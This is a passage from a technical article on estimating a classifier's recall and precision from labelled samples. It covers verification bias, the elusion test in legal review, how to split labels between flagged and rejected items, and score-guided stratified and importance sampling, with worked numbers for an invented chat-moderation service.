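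Their main simulation extends the argument to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. They generated 5,000 patients, about 10% of them ill, and a test with a true AUC of 0.750. They then hid the diagnoses of all but 10% of the patients, who counted as verified. The chance of being verified was 0.6% for a patient in the lowest tenth of test scores and 34% for one in the highest tenth. In five runs on the same patients, the corrected AUC was 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. In each run, between zero and four of the verified patients with below-median scores were ill.

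Cronin and Vickers then ran 2,000 repetitions for each of several verification rates, and used the bootstrap to compute intervals.

| Patients verified | Mean corrected AUC | Middle 95% of estimates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 60%, mostly high scores | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30%, mostly high scores | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10%, mostly high scores | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
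| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost no low scores | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Verifying 10% of patients fairly evenly gave better results than verifying 60% but almost none of those with low scores. The results depended on how many ill patients with low scores the verification found, and the total number of labels was a poor guide to that number. With 10% verified in the usual way, the estimate from 5,000 patients was about as precise as one from 100 fully verified patients.

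Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. This fairly describes the individual estimates, but the average corrected AUC was close to the truth in all but the last row. The bootstrap also causes some of the poor coverage, because it can only resample the few false negatives already found.

Two published studies had the same weakness. One reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical cancer screening test after 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. A single false negative would have reduced it to 70%. The other reported an AUC of 0.86 for a prostate cancer blood test in men under 60, and one cancer among those with the lowest results would have lowered it to 0.78. Cronin and Vickers estimate, from a trial that offered biopsies regardless of the blood test, that this group contained well over 100 missed cancers. By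 contrast, a heart disease study found 32 false negatives and reported a recall of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

### Items from the same user or conversation

The exact interval assumes that each labelled item is a separate random draw. This holds if the operator draws 500 conversations individually from the whole rejected pool, even when some users wrote hundreds of the conversations in that pool. In Anglin's simulations, intervals that ignored authorship contained the true value about 95% of the time when texts were drawn directly from the whole population.

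It is different if the operator draws users and labels several conversations from each, or draws conversations and labels every message. One person's messages tend to share slang and subject matter, so the classifier often misses several or none of them. The design effect, by which the variance grows, is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the average number of items per user and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one user's items are. Dividing the number of labelled items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

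Suppose the chat service's 500 rejected conversations came from 50 random users, ten from each, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 263. If the labellers found no misses, the lower limit on recall would fall from about 57% to 42%. If each user's conversations were all alike, the effective sample size would be only 50, and the limit would be 12%. ρ can't be estimated from a sample without misses, so it has to come from earlier data or a cautious assumption.

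Ignoring clusters can greatly reduce an interval's coverage. Anglin simulated samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, a true metric value of 90% and ρ of about 0.11. Unadjusted Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, raised coverage to 94.7% in samples of 20 people. A bootstrap that resampled people first and then texts within each person did equally well after Anglin added an artificial person with one success and one failure.

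For two-pool recall, the bootstrap should resample whole users, keeping each user's flagged and rejected conversations together, because the two pools are not independent when they share users. The bootstrap still doesn't give a usable interval when the sample contains no missed positives. If the budget allows, it's better to label a few conversations from each of many users than many conversations from each of a few users.

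### The elusion test in legal document review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. To check the search, lawyers read a random sample of the null set, the documents the search did not return. The share they find relevant is the elusion rate, or false omission rate.

In July 2023, Favro ruled on such a test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, as special master (a court-appointed official) in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius had reviewed 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The full null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so this rate implies about 550 missed documents (Favro used the rounded rate and got 530). The exact interval runs from about 70 to 2,000 missed documents.

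The order doesn't report recall. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents in the round of searches the test was meant to check. If those were all the relevant documents the searches had found, recall was about 9%, even though the elusion rate was below one in a thousand.

O2COOL then proposed another search term, which found 28 documents in the null set, all relevant. Favro noted that the sample had contained none of them, questioned the test's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order was reasonable, but the absence of those 28 documents from the sample is weak evidence against it. The sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so even a perfectly random sample of that size would have contained none of them about 89% of the time.

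Favro's other, stronger concern was that Deal Genius may have added hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents to the null set when it exported two entire mailboxes, including emails from outside the relevant period. Adding irrelevant documents lowers the elusion rate without changing the number of missed documents. If the chat service added another 990,000 harmless conversations to its rejected pool, its elusion rate would halve to 0.2%, but its recall would still be 66.9%.

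A fixed benchmark for elusion is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of recall. Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In the chat service, a rate of 2% would mean 19,800 missed positives and a recall of 28.8%.

Elusion samples can also leave out some of the rejected documents. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes reviews in which software chooses documents for people to read and learns from their decisions. The usual elusion sample covers only unread documents, so it misses relevant ones that reviewers wrongly rejected. In the article's hypothetical review, 250,000 documents are marked relevant, 750,000 are marked irrelevant and 4 million are unread. Sampling only the unread documents gives a recall estimate of 76%. Sampling all three groups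 gives 37%, mostly because an estimated 300,000 of the documents marked irrelevant are relevant.

The article also reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which estimated recall was 100% from an elusion sample but 64% from an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection. According to ACEDS, courts in two large cases, over insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers, refused to accept validation by elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. The article's author has advised plaintiffs in both cases, but it is statistically correct that the sample of rejected documents must cover everything that was not handed over.

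### The two-pool recall certificate

The operator often has only a sample of the flagged items as well, so the number of true positives is also uncertain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine two exact bounds into a guaranteed lower limit on recall. The operator first divides the allowed chance of error, such as 5%, between the two pools. The flagged sample gives a lower bound M_L on the number of true positives, the rejected sample gives an upper bound M_U on the number of missed ones, and

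recall ≥ M_L / (M_L + M_U).

Each bound fails with probability at most its share of the 5%, so both hold together at least 95% of the time. This guarantee requires that the labels are correct and that the classifier and threshold were fixed before anyone examined the labels.

In the worked example, a filter selects 30,000 sentences from a collection of 100,000. People find 100 relevant sentences among 500 selected ones and none among 300 excluded ones. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each pool, there are at least 4,983 true positives and at most 853 missed ones, so recall is at least 85.3%. One miss among the 300 would raise the upper bound on missed positives to 1,287 and reduce the lower bound on recall to 79%. Two misses would reduce it to 75%.

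In the chat service, suppose 400 of 500 sampled flagged conversations are true positives and a sample of 500 rejected ones contains no misses. Splitting the 5% error probability equally between the two pools then gives a 95% lower confidence bound on recall of about 51%. Allotting 4.5% to the rejected pool and 0.5% to the flagged pool raises the bound to about 55%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected pool. The operator must choose the split before seeing the labels. If the rejected sample contains two misses, which is the average result, an equal split gives a bound of only 35%.

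The operator can also apply the method to strata by calculating an upper bound on the missed positives in each stratum of the rejected pool and adding the bounds. This can produce a weaker guarantee than a simple random sample. Suppose the operator divides the 500 rejected labels equally between the near-miss band and the rest of the pool, and finds 15 misses in the band and none elsewhere. With the 8,000 true positives known, the guaranteed recall is 30%, compared with 39% for a simple random sample containing two misses. The guarantee is weaker because finding no misses among the 250 labels outside the band is still consistent with nearly 14,000 missed positives there.

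Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who showed that flagged labels alone cannot bound the number of misses, also prove how many rejected labels an audit needs. Ruling out m or more misses among N rejected items takes on the order of N/m. More precisely, consider an audit that wrongly rules out m misses with probability at most δ, and that succeeds with probability at least 1 − β when there are no misses at all. If there are in fact none, it must label on average at least

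(1 − β − δ) × N/m

rejected items. This holds even if the audit labels the whole flagged pool and chooses each item in light of the labels so far.

The proof starts with a pool that has no misses, where the audit labels T rejected items and approves the pool. Now suppose that m random items in that pool are positive instead. The chance that the audit labels any of them is at most mT/N. If it labels none, the labels are the same as before, so the audit approves a pool that it should not. For such errors to be rare, T must be large.

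To guarantee 90% recall with 8,000 known true positives, the chat service must rule out 889 or more misses, so N/m is about 1,114. With δ and β both at 5%, any valid audit needs at least 1,000 labels on average. A simple random sample needs about 3,330 labels and must contain no misses, so another design that makes no assumptions about where the misses are could save at most about 70% of the labels. With the simple random sample, a classifier is likely to pass only if its recall is well above 90%. If it had 500 missed positives, and therefore a true recall of 94%, the sample would contain no misses only 19% of the time.

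## Dividing the labels between flagged and rejected items

An operator has to choose the sample's size and how to divide it between flagged and rejected items. The precision estimate depends only on the labels for flagged items, but most of the error in the recall estimate comes from the labels for rejected items.

### The best split for recall

The formula behind the log-ratio interval shows how much each pool adds to the error in recall. Let O₁ be the odds that a flagged item is positive, and O₀ the odds that a rejected item is. In the invented chat service, O₁ is 8,000/2,000, or 4, and O₀ is 3,960/986,040, or about 0.004. If people label n₁ flagged items and n₀ rejected ones, the variance of the logarithm of missed positives over true positives is approximately

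V = 1/(n₁O₁) + 1/(n₀O₀),

and the standard error of recall, R, is approximately R(1 − R)√V.

Suppose the operator moves one label from the flagged pool to the rejected pool. The first term of V rises by about 1/(n₁²O₁) and the second falls by about 1/(n₀²O₀). Moving labels reduces the error until the rise equals the fall, which happens when

n₁/n₀ = √(O₀/O₁).

For the chat service this is about 0.032, so about 31 of 1,000 labels should go to flagged conversations and 969 to rejected ones.

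Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) prove this result in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* and express it as an over-sampling ratio, the fraction of flagged items labelled divided by the fraction of rejected items labelled. The best ratio for the chat service is about 3.1. An even split, which has a ratio of 99, would be best for recall only if flagged and rejected items were equally likely to be positive, in which case the classifier would be useless.

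The table compares five ways to divide 1,000 labels. The standard errors are rough because there are so few missed positives, but they are good enough to compare the splits.

| Flagged labels | Rejected labels | Expected missed positives | Standard error of recall | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 4.0 | 11.6 points | 12.6 points |
| 31 | 969 | 3.9 | 11.4 points | 7.2 points |
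| 200 | 800 | 3.2 | 12.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 15.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 800 | 200 | 0.8 | 24.7 points | 1.4 points |

An even split of 1,000 labels estimates recall only about as precisely as 530 labels split optimally. People choose the even split partly because it suits precision. However, the error in the recall estimate changes little between 10 and 200 flagged labels, so the operator can estimate precision much more accurately with almost no loss of accuracy for recall. Webber found that giving 20% of the labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest kept recall intervals close to their minimum width in a range of conditions, but warned that this would make precision harder to estimate. The warning seems too strong for the 5,000 labels in that comparison, because 1,000 flagged labels give precision a margin of error of about three percentage points at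 worst.

A sample made up mostly of flagged items can leave too few rejected ones to estimate recall. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts passages from platforms' terms and conditions. The sample had 60 passages that the classifier had put in a category and 15 that it had not, and the paper acknowledges that the 15 support "little inference about recall".

### How many labels each target takes

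Operators usually state a target as a margin b, the half-width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. For precision P, the number of flagged labels needed is

n₁ = P(1 − P) × (1.96/b)².

With a precision of 80% and a margin of five points, this is about 250. For recall, the total under the best split is

n₁ + n₀ = [1.96 × R(1 − R)/b]² × (1/√O₁ + 1/√O₀)².

Estimating recall in the chat service with a margin of five points takes about 20,000 labels, 610 on flagged items and 19,360 on rejected items. The rejected sample would contain about 77 missed positives, and the margin depends mostly on that number. A margin of ten points would take about 5,000 labels.

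Labelling more flagged conversations does little to reduce the number of rejected ones that need labels. If the operator labelled all 10,000 flagged conversations, they would still need to label about 18,800 rejected ones to get a five-point margin. *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, by Holtman, Berger and colleagues, recommends checking everyone who tests positive and a random sample of the others when the definitive check is costly. This makes sense when few people test positive, but here the operator would have to label over 9,000 more flagged conversations to avoid labelling about 600 rejected ones.

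An operator with targets for both metrics can combine the two calculations:

1. Find the number of flagged labels that the precision target needs.
2. Find the number of flagged labels that the best split for recall would use, and take the larger of the two numbers as n₁.
3. Find the number of rejected labels that brings recall within its margin: n₀ = 1/(O₀ × [(b/(1.96 × R(1 − R)))² − 1/(n₁O₁)]).

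For margins of five points on precision and ten on recall, precision needs 250 labels on flagged items and the best split for recall would use about 150, so the operator labels 250 flagged items and about 4,780 rejected ones. The total is only about 40 more than recall alone would need. For margins of five points on both, the 610 labels on flagged items already estimate precision to within about three points. Skipping the second step and labelling only 250 flagged items would raise the total by about 3%.

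### Monitoring at Yahoo Mail

Shang and colleagues applied their formula to classifiers that sorted emails into categories such as travel and invoices. Yahoo wanted to check precision and recall regularly, each to within five percentage points. The table shows the labelling plans for three classifiers, based on pre-launch results.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
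| Flagged emails per 100 rejected | 4.6 | 3.3 | 45.8 |
| Precision | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Recall | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Over-sampling ratio | 1.51 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Flagged labels | 307 | 265 | 141 |
| Rejected labels | 4,410 | 4,340 | 306 |
| Total labels | 4,717 | 4,605 | 447 |

The formula gives a ratio of about 0.38 for the third classifier, but Shang and colleagues raised any ratio below 1.00 to 1.00. This required no extra labels here, because estimating precision already needed about 140 labels on flagged items.

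Another example in the paper is a random sample of 5,000 emails for a classifier like the second one. Its margins were 5.3 points for precision and 6.2 for recall, so it missed both targets. But the recall margin comes from the textbook formula for a proportion, which does not use the sizes of the flagged and rejected pools. If the operator knows those sizes and weights the labels accordingly, the same 5,000 labels give a recall margin of about 4.8 points. Most of the improvement in the recall margin therefore comes from using the pool sizes, while over-sampling the flagged emails mainly narrows the precision margin.

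Shang and colleagues tested their intervals by simulating 12 combinations of recall, pool sizes and over-sampling ratio, with precision fixed at 90% and 1,000 samples drawn for each. The log-ratio intervals contained the true recall in 93.6% to 96.1% of samples. The expected number of missed positives was about ten or more in every combination, so the results support the formulas for samples of that kind. They are consistent with the same interval's 81% coverage in the chat service, where 500 labels on rejected items contained only two missed positives on average.

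### Why the best ratios are mild

If D is the size of the rejected pool divided by that of the flagged pool, and missed positives are rare, the best over-sampling ratio is approximately

√[D × (1 − P) × (1 − R)/R].

The square root keeps the ratio small. D was between about 2 and 30 for the Yahoo classifiers and is 99 in the chat service. High precision reduces the ratio further, because labelling a few flagged items is then enough to estimate the number of true positives accurately.

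The ratio of rejected to flagged labels becomes extreme when a classifier flags very little and performs badly. If it flagged one item in 10,000, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 30%, the best ratio would be about 108, so only about 1% of the labels would go to flagged items.

Medical researchers derived the same split decades earlier, from the Begg–Greenes formulas, in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* (Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, 1994). For a disease that affects 1% of people and a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, 6.2% of the definitive checks should go to people who test positive, compared with 1.7% if both groups were checked at the same rate. The better split needs 11% fewer checks in total. The reduction is about 50% when sensitivity is 30%, and negligible when sensitivity is above 80%. In the chat service, the best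 split needs only about 4% fewer labels than labelling both pools at the same rate. Avoiding giving each pool half the labels matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

### When the guess of recall is wrong

These formulas require a value for recall, which the operator is trying to estimate. The next table shows what happens if the operator uses various guesses for recall to plan for a margin of five points, when the true recall is 66.9%.

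| Guessed recall | Labels planned | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,900 | 6.2 points |
| 66.9% | 20,000 | 5.0 points |
| 75% | 21,100 | 4.9 points |
| 90% | 14,300 | 6.0 points |
| 95% | 8,300 | 7.9 points |
| 99% | 1,900 | 17.6 points |

Optimistic guesses do the most harm because they lead operators to plan too few labels. For example, an operator who believed the naive recall of 99.5% from a matched sample would plan fewer than 1,000.

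For a given number of true positives, the required number of labels is highest when recall is about 75%. Fewer are needed at lower recall because missed positives are more common and so easier to find, and at higher recall because the same relative error in their number changes recall less. An operator who has a good estimate of the number of true positives but no idea of recall can therefore plan for 75%, and the sample will be large enough whatever the recall is.

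A pilot sample can avoid some of that expense. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* calls this a common remedy when a design depends on unknown quantities. Suppose the operator guesses a recall of 90% and begins with 2,500 random rejected conversations. The operator would expect about two missed positives among them, but the labellers will find about ten. The operator then recalculates the total and draws the remaining conversations at random from the same pool. Holtman and colleagues similarly advise checking the observed prevalence partway through a study, in case the sample size needs to change.

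The pilot has to be large enough to contain missed positives. A pilot of 500 rejected conversations has a 13.5% chance of containing none, and the formula would then allocate no more labels to the rejected group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids such zeros by adding one success and one failure to each group's pilot results. Its pilot has about ten labels from each true class, which suits a language model judge that makes frequent errors. Ten rejected conversations from the chat service would almost always contain no missed positives, and the adjustment would then give an estimated false omission rate of 8.3%, about 20 times too high.

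Economists have studied the same difficulty in experiments with a treated group and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that a split calculated from a small pilot can be worse than an even one if outcomes vary about equally in the two groups. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, notes that if all of a group's pilot outcomes are identical, the calculated split gives that group no further observations. Yamin proposes a rule that moves away from an even split only as far as the pilot's evidence justifies.

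Neither result justifies defaulting to an even split when estimating recall, because the two pools are known to differ greatly. Labelling both pools at the same rate, or using Webber's 20:80 split, is safer. Yamin's suggested pilot size, roughly the total number of labels raised to the power of two-thirds, is also poorly suited to this problem. For 20,000 labels it gives a pilot of about 740, which would contain only about three missed positives.

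An operator who monitors a classifier regularly can use the previous round as the pilot. Shang and colleagues give formulas for this, and in their example the best ratio stayed between 1.821 and 1.823 however much weight they gave the earlier results. The required total number of labels is more sensitive, so the operator should recalculate it if recall may have changed.

### When the budget supports only a lower bound

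The formulas for the margin assume that each cell of the confusion matrix contains at least five to ten labelled items. In the chat service, finding ten missed positives requires labelling about 2,500 rejected items, and the margin on recall is then about 14 points. An operator who can't label that many should plan for a lower bound on recall instead.

To show that recall is at least t, the operator has to show that the classifier missed at most F(1 − t)/t positives, where F is the number of true positives. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on reusing a language model's earlier answers in database searches, uses this limit to decide how many rejected items to check. For a recall of 50% and 8,000 true positives, the limit is 8,000 missed positives. Labelling about 370 rejected conversations and finding no positives would be enough to show this at 95% confidence. But the chat service's classifier,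 whose recall is 66.9%, would pass that test only 23% of the time. If the operator instead labels 2,250 rejected conversations and allows up to 11 missed positives, the classifier passes about 80% of the time at the same confidence level.

Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, makes the same criticism of tests in legal document review that allow no missed documents. For a minimum recall of 70%, the number of labels such a test needs is about 12 divided by the prevalence, or roughly 1,000 in the chat service. But a search is more likely to fail the test than pass it unless its recall is above 94%.

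Dimm's alternative draws its sample from the whole population in stages. With a dividing line of 75% recall, reviewers label random items until they have found 25 positives. The classifier passes if it flagged at least 24 of them and fails if it flagged 14 or fewer. Otherwise the reviewers continue to 50 positives, and if necessary to 100, 200 and 400, with new limits at each stage. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 2.5% if recall is below 70% or above 80%.

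At the chat service's prevalence of 1.2%, finding one positive takes about 84 labels. The test would need about 4,100 labels on average for a classifier with a recall of 90%, 7,100 for one with 65%, and 22,800 for one with exactly 75%.

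## Using model scores to choose items and sharpen estimates

Estimating the chat service's recall to within five points takes about 20,000 labels when the operator draws rejected conversations at random, because only one in 250 is a missed positive. The classifier scores every conversation before anyone reads it, so the operator can reduce that number by giving likely misses a higher chance of selection and correcting for this with sampling weights.

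Evaluators can use a classifier's own scores to choose the sample that tests it, because the score sets only an item's inclusion probability π, while a person decides the label. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided that every item's π is known and above zero. Labelling only the 1,000 highest-scored rejected conversations breaks that condition, because the other 989,000 have no chance of selection.

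### Score bands and Neyman allocation

The simplest way to use scores is to divide the rejected pool into score bands and draw a random sample from each. In the example, 6% of the 49,500 conversations in the near-miss band are positive, compared with about 0.105% of the other 940,500.

Neyman allocation divides the labels in proportion to each stratum's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's miss rate. This product is about 11,760 for the band and 30,500 for the rest, so out of 1,000 labels the band gets 278 and the rest 722. The standard error of the estimated number of missed positives is the sum of the two products divided by √1,000, or 1,336. The table compares this allocation with other ways of dividing the labels.

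| Rule for dividing 1,000 labels | Near-miss band | Rest of the pool | Standard error of missed positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 950 | 1,976 |
| In proportion to size | 50 | 950 | 1,935 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 1,462 |
| Neyman | 278 | 722 | 1,336 |
| In proportion to missed positives | 750 | 250 | 1,976 |
| Neyman, with a badly wrong miss rate | 926 | 74 | 3,566 |

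With the Neyman split, 1,000 labels give as precise an estimate of recall as about 2,190 random ones, and the standard error falls from 11.1 to 7.5 points. The 750/250 split would find about 45 missed positives, eleven times as many as a simple random sample, but its recall estimate would be no more precise, because each miss found outside the band would represent 3,762 conversations.

The last row shows what happens if the scores imply a miss rate of one in a million outside the band, about a thousandth of the true rate. More than nine in ten samples would contain no misses from outside the band, so the operator would usually overestimate recall and have no sign of the problem. Smaller mistakes do much less harm. If the operator assumed a tenth of the true rate, the standard error would be 1,521.

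Even with the correct Neyman split, one or two misses found outside the band can change the recall estimate substantially. The sample contains about 17 misses from the band on average but fewer than one from outside it, where 47% of samples contain none. With the average number of misses in the band, estimated recall would be 72.9% if the labellers found no misses outside it, 65.2% if they found one and 58.9% if they found two. Finding none among the 722 labels outside the band is consistent, at 95% confidence, with almost 3,900 missed positives there.

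*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) recommends proportional allocation as the default. In its tests on estimating an image classifier's accuracy, Neyman allocation based on inaccurate scores sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. Proportional allocation avoids that risk, but it would reduce the chat service's standard error by only 2%. When misses are rare, nearly all the benefit comes from sampling the bands at different rates. An operator who distrusts the scores can still oversample the near misses, but by less than the formula gives.

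### A simulation with a comment filter

Wei and colleagues tested score bands on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, using their keyword filter for toxic comments. The filter doesn't produce scores, so they trained a separate language model on labelled comments and used its scores to sort the comments the filter had let through. Of these, 4.1% were toxic. They aimed to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. An estimate that accurate takes about 2,250 labels if the comments are chosen at random, and it puts the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

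They compared bands of equal width on the score scale with bands that each held the same number of comments, and varied the number of bands. They also compared three allocations:

- Equal allocation gives every band the same number of labels.
- Pilot allocation labels a fixed number of comments in each band, adds one artificial positive and one artificial negative, and uses the results to approximate the Neyman split.
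- Optimal allocation uses the true miss rates, which a real operator would not know.

The best combinations needed as few as half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. Bands with equal numbers of comments did better than bands of equal width, and pilot allocation did better than equal allocation. Using too many bands wasted labels because each band needed its own pilot. When Wei and colleagues made toxic comments rarer by using a stricter definition, larger pilots helped but more bands did not.

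They also applied the method to six Reddit communities, using 50 labels in each of eight bands per community. The projected savings ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the model that scored comments for personal attacks was trained on a different community's comments. The largest projected saving reduced the number of labels needed from 2,567 to 1,488. These projections are rough because each is based on only 400 labels. Personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the visible comments, so an operator whose misses are as rare as the chat service's would need much larger pilots.

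A second model can supply scores for a filter that has none. It can also help when a classifier has its own scores, because those are least useful for its confident misses, and a model trained on different data may give some of those items high scores.

### Importance sampling

With score bands, two conversations with nearly identical scores can have very different chances of being selected if a boundary falls between them. Importance sampling instead gives each conversation i its own probability qᵢ of being selected in each draw. The operator makes m draws with replacement and gives each selection a weight of 1/(m × qᵢ). A conversation drawn twice needs only one label but counts twice.

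If a model gives an accurate probability pᵢ that each rejected item is positive, the best qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. The variance of the estimated total depends on the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the pool, and this choice minimises the sum. A near miss in the example is 57 times as likely to be positive as a conversation from the rest of the pool, so it should be about 7.5 times as likely to be drawn. Making qᵢ proportional to pᵢ itself gives the same variance as ignoring the scores, which is why the 750/250 split gained nothing.

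Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, derive the best sampling probabilities for metrics that are ratios. For recall R, the probability of sampling an item should be proportional to (1 − R)√p if it was flagged and R√p if it was rejected. The higher the recall, the more the sampling should favour rejected items. The operator has to guess R in advance, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate noisier.

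Yilmaz and colleagues found that trusting a model's probabilities could lead to overconfidence, so they moved each one a tenth of the way towards 0.5. This works better when positives are common than when they are rare. In the chat service, it would raise the probability for near misses from 6% to 10.4% and for other rejected conversations from 0.105% to 5.1%, so a near miss would be only 1.4 times as likely to be drawn as any other rejected conversation. The standard error would be about 1,725, compared with 1,336 for the Neyman split. Moving the probabilities towards the expected miss rate instead of 0.5 would be a better safeguard here.

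Yilmaz and colleagues also propose Poisson sampling, which decides separately for each item, with its own probability, whether to label it. The operator can guarantee labels for the most influential items by setting their probabilities to one. Yilmaz and colleagues show that Poisson sampling has a lower expected error than importance sampling with replacement. Its drawback is that the number of labels varies from one draw to the next.

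### A minimum probability for every item

An inclusion probability just above zero is enough to keep the estimated number of missed positives unbiased, but the estimate can still be badly wrong in every sample. Suppose the model is so confidently wrong about the 990 missed positives outside the near-miss band that each has an inclusion probability of one in 100,000. About 99% of samples would contain none of them, and estimated recall would be around 72.9%. In the remaining 1%, one of these positives would add 100,000 to the estimated number of misses, and estimated recall would fall to about 7%.

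The remedy is to draw a fixed share of the sample at random from the whole pool. If the operator uses the scores for 800 of the 1,000 draws and ignores them for the other 200, no weight can exceed 4,950, five times the weight in a simple random sample. At worst, the resulting estimate is about as uncertain as one from the 800 score-based draws alone. The weights must use each conversation's combined probability under both kinds of draw.

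Very unequal weights let a few items dominate the estimate. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which Kish defined as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², summed over the labelled items,

where wᵢ is the sampling weight. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal and falls as they diverge. It was designed for surveys in which the weights are unrelated to the quantity of interest, so it can mislead when scores have guided the sampling. The Neyman split of 1,000 labels has an effective sample size of 794, although for estimating missed positives it is worth about 2,190 random labels.

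### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing service Pinterest has used scores in this way every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Each post has a sampling weight in a different sense from the one used so far, a number that raises its chance of selection:

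w = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε),

where C is the post's number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the selection, and the small constant ε keeps every w above zero. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content can still enter the sample.

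The system selects posts as they stream in, without storing the full list. For each post it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(U)/w, where w is the post's sampling weight. It keeps the m posts with the smallest results, where m is the number of posts to be labelled that day. If τ is the largest result it keeps, a post's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − e^(−wτ). A language model then labels the sample, so its errors also affect the estimates.

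To estimate prevalence, the system weights each sampled post by its views divided by its probability of selection. With both exponents at 1, the views cancel, and the weight is proportional to 1/s (ignoring ε). A post with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a score of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. The estimate is the total weight of the rule-breaking posts divided by the total weight of all sampled posts. The same sample gives separate estimates by country or by part of the app, because the system stores how each sampled post's views were distributed.

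Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Such a gain usually helps, but the 750/250 split shows that an elevenfold increase in positives can leave the estimate no more precise. Dobi and colleagues do not report how much narrower the production intervals became, so their simulation is better evidence about the precision of the estimates.

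The simulation had 300,000 invented posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules, and 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, a fifth of the sample was positive, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, which is wider than without scores, and the effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of labels.

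This reversal occurs because the estimate divides by a total that also comes from the sample, and harmless posts with very low scores have enormous weights in that total. Calculations from the simulation's score distributions indicate that dividing by the known total of views would have made the interval at an exponent of 4 about a fifth as wide as it was without scores. An operator who knows the size of the rejected pool should therefore use it instead of estimating it.

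That calculation still doesn't justify steep exponents. Only about one in 500 of the simulation's rule-breaking posts has a score below 0.3, so the simulation contains almost no confident misses, and its ε of one in a million would offer little protection against them. For real traffic, Dobi and colleagues give sound advice: use the smallest exponent that yields enough positives. They also recommend tracking the number of positives alongside the effective sample size, because in their tests less accurate scores widened the interval but barely changed the effective sample size.

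### Combining strata with importance sampling

Importance sampling leaves the number of labels in each part of the pool to chance. In stratified importance sampling, the operator fixes that number for each stratum and uses unequal probabilities only within strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give each stratum labels in proportion to its size and make the probabilities within it proportional to a power of a score. They then average the strata's weighted estimates, again in proportion to size.

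Fixing the number of labels in each stratum removes one source of chance variation, but proportional allocation also takes labels away from strata where importance sampling would have concentrated them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats plain importance sampling when the benefit outweighs this loss, and that it beats ordinary stratified sampling when the unequal probabilities reduce the variance within strata on average. An operator cannot check either condition before labelling, so the experiments are a better guide to how often the method helps.

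The experiments estimated overall error rates on six data sets. The table shows relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 2 means the method halved the mean squared error.

| Data set and number of labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
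| Credit default, 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10), 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10), 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Small digit images, 40 | | 2.28 | 2.52 |
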